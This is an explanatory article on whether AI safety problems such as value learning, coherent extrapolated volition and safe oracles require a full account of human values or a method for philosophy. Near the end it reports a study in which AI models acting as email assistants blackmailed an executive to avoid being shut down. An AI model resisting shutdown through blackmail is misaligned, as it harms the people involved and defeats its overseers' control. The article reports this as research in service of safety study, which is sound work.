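# Values-complete and metaphilosophy-complete problems in AI safety

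## What "values-complete" and "metaphilosophy-complete" mean

AI safety studies how to build artificial intelligence systems that do not cause serious harm. Many of its problems sound like engineering, such as making a machine finish a task without side effects, accept being switched off, or answer questions and do nothing else. Some researchers suspect that a number of these problems cannot be solved separately as engineering. To tell harmful side effects from harmless ones, for example, a machine needs to know something about what people care about, and it may need to know everything they care about. Other problems seem to depend on questions that philosophers have not settled, such as which beings are conscious or how a rational agent should respond to a threat.

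A problem is *values-complete* if solving it requires a full account of human values and such an account would be enough to solve it. A problem is *metaphilosophy-complete* if the same is true of a reliable method for settling philosophical questions. Web searches in several wordings found neither hyphenated term, so both are best treated as informal labels. The definitions here are reconstructions modeled on three older terms: "NP-complete" in theoretical computer science, then "AI-complete", then "FAI-complete".

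### Where "complete" comes from

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. They count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a "yes", however long it takes to find that evidence. Suppose a host has fifty guests, some pairs of whom are enemies, and wants to know whether some group of twenty contains no two enemies. There are about 47 trillion groups of twenty to try, but the host can check any proposed group by looking at 190 pairs.

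A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, a second problem is whether the host can send thirty guests home so that every hostile pair loses at least one member. A group of twenty guests has no enemies in it exactly when sending the other thirty home breaks up every hostile pair, so the two problems have the same answer. Software that solves the second problem can therefore solve the first if the host asks about thirty departures instead of twenty places.

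A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Both party problems are NP-complete. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because no algorithm solves it and so it lies outside NP. A fast solver for one NP-complete problem would give us a fast solver for every problem in NP, since we could translate any instance into the NP-complete problem and solve it there. Nobody knows whether such a solver exists.

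To show by reduction that problem B is at least as hard as problem A, one has to translate A into B, so that a solver for B can also solve A. If a solver for A would help with B, that shows only that B is no harder than A. These two directions are easy to confuse, including in AI safety. "A full account of human values would let a machine avoid harmful side effects" means only that such an account is sufficient. To show that avoiding side effects is as hard as specifying human values, one has to argue that people could extract a full account of human values from a machine that reliably avoided harmful side effects.

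### From AI-complete to FAI-complete

Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, traces the first borrowing to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who proposed "AI-complete" in the 1980s. By 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defined a problem as AI-complete if its solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence. Its examples were human-level vision and language understanding. This definition covers only half of what "complete" means in complexity theory. LessWrong, the online forum where much of the vocabulary of AI safety took shape, defines the term more strongly, so that solving an AI-complete problem is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence. Its entry adds that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem seems.

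Yampolskiy tried to improve on that by defining a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that can compute anything at least one human mind can compute. He called a problem an AI problem if the Human Oracle can solve it, and AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can also convert every other AI problem into it. His first example was the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. His proof is that any problem a human can solve can be put to the machine as a question during the test. He then used reductions to find other AI-complete problems, as Richard Karp had done in 1972 to show that 21 problems are NP-complete. A system that answers questions as well as a human could pass the Turing test, so question answering is AI-complete. Text-to-speech software turns written questions into spoken ones, so understanding speech is AI-complete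 as well.

On Yampolskiy's account, chess is not AI-complete because the starting position on a chessboard can encode only a limited amount of information, so it cannot represent an arbitrary question. Question answering is AI-complete only if a question may refer back to earlier ones; for isolated trivia questions, he noted, IBM's Watson was already good enough. Writing programs to order is AI-hard but not AI-complete, because some assignments, such as "write a program that passes the Turing test", were beyond any human. So narrowing the range of instances can move a problem in or out of the class, even if the subject matter stays the same.

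The formal definition of AI-completeness warrants only limited confidence, because the Human Oracle is stipulated and the reduction to the Turing test works almost by definition. Machine translation and computer vision both appeared on lists of probable AI-complete problems, yet useful software for both arrived years before any system that researchers broadly accepted as generally intelligent. Either the software solved an easier version of the problem or the label was wrong. A claim of completeness is a conjecture about what a solution must contain, and a clever partial solution can refute it.

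The term "FAI-complete" applies the same pattern to AI safety. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that is safe and good for people. The earliest known use is in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew the analogy with "AI-complete" and applied the new term to a machine that could answer any question, including how to write Friendly AI. LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. According to the same entry, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, held that *any* safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete. The entry names three designs that were supposed to be easier: an oracle that only answers questions, a tool that only calculates, and a "nanny" of limited intelligence that only prevents anyone from building something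 more dangerous.

That is a very broad claim, and its editors seem to have thought so too. An early version in the edit history of Alignment Forum's *Fai-Complete* describes two MIRI-affiliated writers as "noticing" that the nanny is FAI-complete, and states that building it *would* require solving all the problems of Friendly AI. The later version says they "argue" the point, and that building it *could* require solving all those problems.

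Another weakness of "FAI-complete" is that it doesn't specify which part of building a Friendly AI is the obstacle. Building one requires an account of what is good and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a way for the machine to rewrite its own code a billion times without losing its goals. The two newer labels each single out one requirement and assume the rest are met. "Could be solved given a full account of human values" therefore has to mean that the problem could be solved given both that account and competent engineering.

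### Human values and their complexity

"Human values" here means whatever people care about for its own sake, including friendship, novelty and good food as well as moral principles. An account of them might describe what people want today or their *values on reflection*, which can differ from what they want today. Values on reflection are what a person or group would value after more information and better thinking, under some chosen procedure.

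Values-complete problems would be easy if a full account of human values fitted into five lines of code, so the label matters only if those values are complicated. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference article that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, is the standard statement of the thesis that they are. On this thesis, an AI that had to do the right thing without consulting people after it was finished would need goals containing a large amount of information, measured by the length of the shortest program that could generate them. The article illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, fair distribution, freedom, peace, adventure and esteem. Freedom can't be dropped from the list on the grounds that people want it only because it makes them happy. An agent that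 cared only about happiness, and had enough power, would ignore freedom and make as many brains as possible, each set to maximum happiness.

The thesis is that human values consist of many independent facts that no single simple principle can generate or compress. It also holds that these values are fragile, meaning that getting a small part wrong can destroy most of the worth of the outcome. In Arbital's example of fragility, an AI has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life but creates nothing of value, because the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

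Natural selection shaped human minds to find fruit trees and detect plots, yet the same minds later worked out general relativity, which no ancestor ever needed. Yudkowsky's explanation is that learning about the world has a small core (prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence), and that whoever learns this core can apply it anywhere. If value has no such core, an AI that behaves well on problems A, B and C may still go wrong on D.

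Arbital's case for incompressibility is mainly a counting argument: most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, so one should expect the same of values. But that is a fact about random strings, and human values came from evolution and culture, not random draws. The argument puts the burden of proof on people who propose a simple formula, but does little more. The case for fragility is weaker still. The byte counts are invented for the illustration, and the loss depends entirely on which part is missing. Most people would consider a world without consciousness worthless, but a world lacking only adventure would be a bit dull.

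The thesis is also limited to goals that programmers write down directly. It allows for indirect methods, in which a machine learns what people value by watching or asking them. Since 2016, language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, without anyone coding a definition of a good life. Storing this information now looks like much less of an obstacle than it did, but a system that has it may not reliably act on it.

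In the discussion beneath the Arbital article, one participant doubted that the exact complexity of human values matters for policy, since nobody is about to commit irrevocably to a written formula. The reply was that it depends on how much of human values a machine needs for modest tasks. If the only uncertainty were about humanity's best long-term destiny, and there were simple ways to recognise a catastrophe when giving a machine an ordinary job, one could build a machine for ordinary jobs and leave the destiny for later. But perhaps it takes most of human values just to have a machine paint every car pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, or to have it pause when somebody presses the pause button. In that case the modest machine is as difficult to build as the ambitious one. Asking whether a problem is values-complete means asking whether solving that particular problem takes most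 of human values.

### Metaphilosophy

In academia, metaphilosophy is the study of the nature of philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* lists its central questions as what philosophy is, what it is for and how one should do it. The term has a more practical meaning in AI safety, mostly because of Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptographic currency. He has written about the subject since at least 2010. He worries that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs together, might act on a wrong philosophical idea and waste most of the future's potential.

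Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Humans can sometimes notice that a situation lies outside their experience, feel confused and reason their way to a principled answer, whereas a trained machine would extrapolate more or less at random. Philosophy may even be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is extremely slow, so it has been most useful when people used it to find faster methods. The philosophy of science produced a method for scientific questions, and logic produced one for mathematics. Metaphilosophy would look for a faster method for philosophy itself.

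He makes the comparison with NP directly. A mathematical proof settles a dispute, and other people can check it, as they can a solution to an NP problem. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument after which a question is closed. He prefers to model philosophy as a kind of Turing machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its own output. Such a machine solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing at the correct answer. It never signals that it has finished, so an observer cannot tell whether the current output is final. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, likewise considers the lack of verification the biggest part of the challenge. The analogy with NP-completeness is weakest on verification, because nobody can check a proposed theory of consciousness the way a host can check a proposed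 guest list in a minute.

Wei Dai uses "solve metaphilosophy" in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) to mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. This requires more than *philosophical competence*, which is the ability to reach good answers whether or not one can explain how. An AI might have that ability even if nobody has a theory of philosophical reasoning. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that this ability is important because AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

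Wei Dai doubts that ordinary training can safely teach a machine to reason philosophically. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating ideas, and a gradual change in the thinker that alters how they do both. A machine might learn to imitate the evaluations, but new ideas are rare, so there is little to train on, and the change in the thinker can't be observed. Developers could instead train a model to judge arguments and search for the ones it rates highest, but Dai sees no reason to be confident that the resulting system would keep reasoning well over the long run.

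One of Wei Dai's readers asked how anybody would know that metaphilosophy had been solved, and suggested building better models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with one another and with careful humans. The reply was that all the models might fail on some class of questions that nobody had yet thought to ask. Another objection was that the meta level is no easier than the level below, because philosophers would first have to make a lot of progress on particular problems and notice what their solutions had in common before they could arrive at a general method. The reply was that someone who programs an AI with a good theory of decision-making can have it solve a decision problem that the programmer barely understands. This analogy shows that the general route is possible, but not that it is shorter, and Wei Dai did not claim to expect a solution before general AI arrives. The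 matter was still open in June 2026, when the research group Forethought interviewed him on whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### A small model

A toy example, not taken from any of the works above, makes the difference between "depends on values" and "values-complete" exact. Let V be somebody's values, and let f_V(x) be the right answer to instance x of some problem given V.

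- The problem is *values-free* if f_V is the same for every V.
- It is *values-dependent* if f_V differs for at least two different V.
- It is *values-hard* if one can recover V from f_V, that is, by putting a feasible number of instances to a solver and reading the answers.

A values-complete problem is a values-hard one for which the reverse also holds: given V, one can work out f_V.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and V is a strict ranking of them from best to worst. There are 8! = 40,320 such rankings, so identifying the right one takes log₂(40,320), or about 15.3 bits. Suppose also that a machine gives each outcome a fixed label, either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". There are at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns of labels, so the labels give at most 8 bits of information about V, and at least one pattern must fit 158 or more different rankings. Whoever builds the machine needs to know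 something about V, but far less than the full ranking.

If a machine can correctly identify the better of any two outcomes, its owner can reconstruct the full ranking of eight outcomes with at most 16 well-chosen questions. Four questions pair off the outcomes, five more rank the four winners, and seven place the losers that are still unplaced. Fifteen questions are not always enough, because fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32,768 of the 40,320 possible rankings. Anyone who builds a machine that always compares correctly has therefore built an account of the whole ranking, even if they didn't intend to.

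| What the machine does | Bits revealed | Rankings still possible | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the outcomes | 0 | 40,320 | values-free |
| Names the worst outcome | 3 | 5,040 | values-dependent |
| Compares four fixed pairs that do not overlap | 4 | 2,520 | values-dependent |
| Labels the top three outcomes acceptable | 5.8 | 720 | values-dependent |
| Compares any two outcomes on request | 15.3 | 1 | values-hard |

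The third and fifth rows involve exactly the same kind of question. They differ in the range of instances, as with chess and question answering in Yampolskiy's scheme. The gap in information between a ranking and a set of yes-or-no labels also widens as the number of outcomes grows. For a thousand outcomes, a ranking holds about 8,529 bits and the labels hold at most 1,000.

The model reduces values to a ranking of eight items, but people value some things equally, care about some things much more than others, and disagree with one another. It also assumes there is a definite V to recover, which is doubtful for the values people would hold on reflection.

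A similar test works for metaphilosophy, except that it varies the philosophical position instead of V. Values can differ from person to person, but the correct answer to a philosophical question presumably does not, so the test uses the positions that competent people still hold, any of which might be correct. If the right solution to the problem differs between these positions, the problem depends on philosophy. It is metaphilosophy-hard only if a solver for it could be used to settle philosophical questions in general. A machine that correctly identified conscious beings would settle one old dispute, but would not by itself provide a method for settling the others.

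### Three questions to ask of any problem

The first test for a values-complete problem is whether its right answer changes when the values change. If it doesn't, the problem is values-free. Most of the interesting candidates pass this test easily, so passing it doesn't show much about whether a problem is values-complete.

One question is how much information about values a problem needs. The answer separates the labeller from the machine that can compare any two things. Most of the disagreement is about this question, because an argument that a problem needs *some* information about values can sound much like an argument that it needs all of it. For metaphilosophy, the corresponding question is whether the problem needs one philosophical answer, a few answers or a general method.

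Engineers have long dealt with AI-complete problems by handing the hard step to people. Yampolskiy gives the examples of spammers who hired cheap workers to read the distorted letters meant to keep machines out, and a cheque-cashing company whose staff compared photographs of faces. A machine that cannot determine whether an outcome is acceptable might likewise ask people or postpone the decision. Asking works only if the people know the answer, have time to give it, and are not under the machine's influence when they do.

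How much a problem matters then depends on what one wants from alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the right ends. In the narrow sense, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes about what that is. In the broad sense, it is aligned if its use leads to good outcomes, which includes avoiding grave moral and philosophical errors. An AI that faithfully helps its operator act on a terrible moral theory is aligned only in the narrow sense. Researchers disagree about whether the narrow goal can be pursued separately from the broad one.

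## Working out what people would want on reflection

A machine that correctly worked out what people would want on reflection would produce a full account of human values, and anyone who already had that account would not need the machine. The problem is therefore values-complete almost by definition, as long as "human values" means values on reflection rather than what people want today. It is less clear whether the problem is also metaphilosophy-complete. That depends partly on whether a person's values on reflection are a fact about her that enough data would reveal.

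### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Most work on the problem treats values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "human values" a notoriously imprecise term and traces the preference-based approach to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. In practice, researchers represent preferences with a utility or reward function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes or actions.

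In *ambitious value learning*, an AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The function is meant to capture what humans care about well enough that the AI can improve the world more than people could by themselves. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah presents this as a way to *define* the behaviour people want from an AI, even if the definition is impractical. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could even put a person in any simulated environment, give her false memories of her life so far, and watch what she does.

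*Narrow value learning* aims to learn what somebody wants in one task. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a machine that learns that its user wants to arrange an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner could go on pursuing the user's goals after her death. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. To do that, it would need answers about which creatures matter and how to compare futures with different numbers of people. People's answers to such questions are often inconsistent, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single thing that counts as "what I want".

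To do better than people, an ambitious learner also has to identify which of their actions are mistakes. A perfect model of human behaviour would only let it imitate them. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, also by Christiano, isolates this difficulty by giving the machine unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine then has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. He thought that treating people as rational agents who make random errors works for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

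### Why behaviour does not reveal what someone wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized the difficulty mathematically. They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy π, the rule for what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer R from π.

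An observer who knows a person's policy π perfectly would learn nothing more by watching her longer, but still couldn't infer her reward function from π alone. For *any* reward function, there is a planner that turns it into π, namely the one that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Here is an invented example. Every afternoon Ana can have chocolate cake or fruit salad, and every afternoon she takes the cake. At least four accounts of her fit:

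| Account of Ana | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Her planner | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | serve cake |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | serve fruit |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | takes cake whatever the rewards | anything |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | takes the highest reward unless cake is in sight | hide the cake |

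Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct, for any policy, the maximiser, the minimiser and the agent with no preferences. They call these pairs degenerate. Ana's friends might favour the weak-willed account, especially if she complains every evening that she shouldn't have had the cake. But complaining is also something she does, so it is part of π. The maximiser might complain because she enjoys it, and the minimiser because it is what she hates most.

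A machine that picks the wrong account of what someone wants can do a lot of damage. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and the machine can't determine whether Ana values cake at 1 and fruit at −1, or the reverse. If it serves the wrong one, she gets 2 less than she could have, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, her average loss is 1, whichever she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem that, whatever a machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function.

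When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference would rule out the minimiser if that account were more complex than the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The argument against relying on simplicity has three steps.

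1. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so a program for any fitting account is nearly a program for π. Hence K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some small constant c, and no fitting account can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A short program can turn π into any of the degenerate accounts. For the maximiser, it gives reward 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The degenerate accounts are therefore about as simple as a fitting account can be.
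3. Reversing the sign of R, and making the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So whatever the true account of Ana is, an account on which she wants exactly the opposite is about equally simple.

A preference for simplicity thus does not rule out the degenerate accounts, and would favour them if the true account were much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but do not prove it. A true account has to quantify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of Ana would have to include such differences and specify which are errors. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

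The proof also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the code for the true account of Ana was "0". This assumption weakens the result only a little, because any ordinary language can express a change of sign with little code.

However, people do judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wants are likely. These cannot come from observation alone. One candidate, that people are sincere when they say they regret something, would lead a machine to conclude that Ana would rather have had the fruit. But a similar assumption about thanks would lead it to conclude that a boy who thanks his aunt for an ugly jumper likes it. To avoid such mistakes, the machine must recognise when people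 are just being polite, which requires some of the understanding that the assumption was supposed to provide.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. But the theorem only rules out inference with *no* normative assumptions, and a few uncontroversial ones may be enough. For example, hardly anyone would object to assuming that Ana is not a perfect minimiser.

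More recent work has tested particular assumptions about the planner. Behavioural scientists have found that many people discount the future hyperbolically. They would rather have £100 today than £110 tomorrow, but would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that even if we assume agents of this type, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer watching somebody who is still learning to act well. In one version of their model, the learner's average shortfall against a good strategy shrinks to zero over time, and in another, she settles into choosing better actions with higher probability. They proved guarantees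 for some methods of inference and showed that others can have none. So a definite assumption about how people err can make the problem partly solvable, but somebody has to supply that assumption.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even a perfect account of what Ana wants today would not describe what she would want on reflection. The best-known proposal for getting from one to the other is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward as the goal for a superintelligence. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. His *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

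CEV extends this reasoning to all of humanity:

1. *Give people more knowledge.* This is the correction in the diamond case.
2. *Let them think faster and better.* Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week of thought, and prefer it.
3. *Make them more like the people they wish they were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims it is to protect others, when he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so it does not count as his volition.
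4. *Let them develop together.* People form their values in each other's company, so the extrapolation has to include their influence on one another.
5. *Act where the results agree.* This isn't a majority vote. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.
6. *Apply the procedure to itself.* If people would want the extrapolation done differently, it should change accordingly.

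Yudkowsky wanted the machine to track how uncertain the result of the extrapolation is, how much it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. The less reliable the result, the less the machine should act on it, and it should be especially reluctant to bring about something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. If the extrapolation is too chaotic to use at all, the machine should shut down safely or call a programmer.

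Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, keeps the same basic idea but advises against trying it with the first advanced AI. It suggests starting with a system for limited tasks and leaving CEV for a second one, partly because terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden". A programmer who wants a machine to find out what people would value if they knew more must first decide what counts as knowing more. For example, Ana might count as knowing more about dairy farming once she has read a table of statistics, or only once she has spent a week on a farm.

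Someone also has to decide how to combine people's volitions, and a bad choice can be disastrous. One idea is to let everyone's extrapolated selves negotiate and, if they fail to agree, give all the power to one person chosen at random. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives leverage to people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If anyone else who won the draw would create a good future for all, the draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so she would let the 1% have all the world's resources in exchange for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject random selection as the starting point. Changing one rule of the negotiation could therefore decide the whole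 future, even if nobody's values changed.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Joe Carlsmith makes the general point in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they can lead to different values. Facts about the person need not settle which one is correct, so at some point somebody has to choose.

Suppose Ana could reflect in either of two ways. In the first, she spends a year on dairy farms, then reads moral philosophy, and gives up cake because of the cows. In the second, she reads the philosophy first, becomes convinced that only human pleasure matters, and keeps eating cake even after her year on the farms. Both outcomes are facts about Ana, and a complete scan of her brain might reveal them. It would not reveal which outcome reflects what she *really* values, because that depends on what makes reflection trustworthy. Evidence about Ana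 can help answer that question only after someone has decided what good reflection is.

The machine could ask Ana which procedure to use, much as CEV lets people's wishes determine how it extrapolates them. But if each version of Ana approves of the way she came to her own views, their approval can't decide between the two procedures. Letting present-day Ana decide seems reasonable, but doing so takes a philosophical position, and she has thought about the question for less time than either version.

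The order in which someone hears moral arguments could plausibly affect their conclusions. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah thought it broadly correct that a person who heard one convincing moral argument rather than another would end up with different life goals. Another participant hoped that order would rarely decide whether something he now considers very important stays important or becomes completely unimportant. If he is right, different procedures agree on most of what matters and the choice between them matters less, but nobody has run a reflection long enough to check.

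Arbital defends CEV with an analogy from physics. Two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle it by experiment, and people who disagree about values might likewise agree on a method of extrapolating them. This is a good argument for agreeing on a method early, before anybody knows whom it will favour. But an electron has the same mass whichever sound method the scientists use, whereas Carlsmith doubts that Ana has one set of values that every sound method would find.

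Designers also can't avoid the choice by having the machine learn its final goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains that learning means correcting errors, which requires a standard for what counts as an error. If a machine corrects a supposedly final goal against some standard, that standard is its real final goal. In an example Petersen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine has the goal of realising whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. It can assign 3% probability to one guess about the contents and 17% to another, and update both as it learns more about the writer, but somebody has to specify which envelope to use. Similarly, if a machine is meant to learn what people would value on reflection, somebody has to choose the procedure for idealising their values.

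Is the problem metaphilosophy-complete? It certainly depends on philosophy. Choosing the procedure is a philosophical question, and the extrapolated people would then face many others, such as which animals are conscious and whether it is good to create more happy people. If they reason badly, the resulting values will be wrong. So the machine needs a reliable way to handle such questions, even if it is just a simulation of careful people in good conditions and nobody can explain why it works.

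Completeness also requires the reverse, that a machine which solved this problem could be used to settle philosophical questions in general. It would help with many of them. Asking it whether people would protect octopuses on reflection, for example, would reveal a lot about their considered view of octopus minds. Arbital's article also adopts a theory on which "right" means what one would want under ideal conditions. If that theory is correct, the machine could answer every moral question, but it could not if some moral truths don't depend on what anyone would want. It would also be little help with questions that make no difference to what people want, such as whether numbers exist. The case for metaphilosophy-completeness is therefore good for the parts of philosophy that bear on what matters to people, but weak for the rest.

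### Getting by without the full answer

Perhaps nobody needs to solve the problem soon. Arbital's article on ambitious and narrow learning argues that the narrow approach can achieve more than it seems to. People have many goals that make sense under almost any ultimate values, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources, and better understanding the world and what they want. A machine could use its full abilities to pursue these goals and leave population ethics to its users. It could also help them deliberate by pointing out mistakes they would recognise as such, and they could then define their values as whatever they conclude. In the meantime, people with good assistants could form and carry out very sophisticated plans.

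This postpones the hard part and leaves it to people, which may be the best option. It works only if nothing irreversible happens before they finish and they remain in control. A machine has to learn what "meaningful control" is, which may require knowing a fair amount about human values. Christiano also concedes that machines will eventually make far better long-term plans than humans can, and that the relation between narrow learning and controlling such machines is poorly understood.

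A participant in the discussion with Shah suggested a two-stage version. The AI would first learn how a person wants to work out her values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk to others. It would then learn her values only from lives that went that way. Shah replied that this still rests on an assumption about mistakes, namely that people are right about how they want their lives to go. The participant admitted that he was almost certainly wrong about that. Shah thought the result might still be close enough to the truth for a great future.

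Another possibility is to settle for *partial preferences*, which compare a few options without ranking everything. Arbital describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these choices, so an ambitious learner that requires one cannot represent them. But she doesn't want her pizza poisoned, and a helper can act on that and let her pick her own toppings. Nearly everybody also wants to avoid being injured or losing the people they love. A machine that respected such preferences would avoid many terrible outcomes with far less information than a complete ranking contains. It would have less guidance when asked to do something new, because people often have no preference until somebody asks, and their answer can then depend on the wording of the question.

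Language models give a third reason for optimism. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer if it started with no normative assumptions, but human writing is full of them. Novels, advice columns and court judgments often describe people as tempted, mistaken, insincere or sorry, so a model trained on them can infer that Ana is probably weak-willed and that the boy is probably being polite. The theorem still applies, since writing is also behaviour. A designer still has to assume that people's judgements about each other are mostly trustworthy, but that is much easier to write down than a list of every human bias.

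Some evidence suggests that models can use this knowledge. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate ethical advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. On average, the raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured what readers thought of the advice, so it supports a claim about the model's knowledge of common moral opinion. It does not show that the advice was right or that the model would follow it.

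A system can have such knowledge and still not act on it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators, tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to have the model shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the percentages don't measure how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

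Even a model that always acted on what it had learned would have learned mainly what people have thought so far. Its training text describes many people who changed their minds over a few decades, but nobody who spent a thousand years thinking about which beings matter. If Ana asks what she would want after that much reflection, the model has to extrapolate, and somebody still has to decide how it should do so.

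## Building a machine that only answers questions

If it is so hard to work out what people want, perhaps a powerful machine should only answer questions and leave people to act. Such a machine is called an *oracle*. The oldest completeness claim in AI safety is that a safe oracle is as hard to build as a Friendly AI. Later writers extended this claim to the *tool* and the *nanny*.

### Asking an oracle for everything

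In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that an oracle that accepts any question in English must be at least as hard to build as a Friendly AI. Somebody could ask it "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" and get a Friendly AI by running the answer. A Friendly AI could presumably also answer questions, so the two problems are roughly equivalent.

A version on LessWrong uses "What should I do?" in place of his question, which changes the reduction. A single answer reveals very little about a user's values. But she can also ask about imaginary situations with only two options, and enough of those answers reveal her whole ranking of options. If she also follows every answer, she and the oracle together behave like a Friendly AI.

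An oracle that can answer everything is therefore values-hard. It is also metaphilosophy-hard, because its owner could ask how to settle philosophical questions. Strictly speaking, it is not values-complete, since a full account of human values wouldn't enable it to determine whether numbers exist.

However, the reduction works only if the oracle can answer the question. A machine that answers only chess questions is also an oracle, but no series of chess questions produces the code of a Friendly AI. The reduction therefore doesn't show that every *safe* oracle is FAI-complete, which would require showing that a safe oracle must be able to answer everything.

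Yudkowsky also makes a separate argument about safety in his post. An oracle has to find good answers among a vast number of bad ones, so it needs a goal to guide its thinking. If that goal is slightly wrong, the oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions. Forbidding it to affect the world except through its answers doesn't help, because even a spinning hard drive exerts gravity on things outside the room. Yudkowsky added that he was not calling oracles impossible, but that making a machine do nothing except answer its programmers' questions as they meant them is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". This implies that some of the same difficulties recur, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

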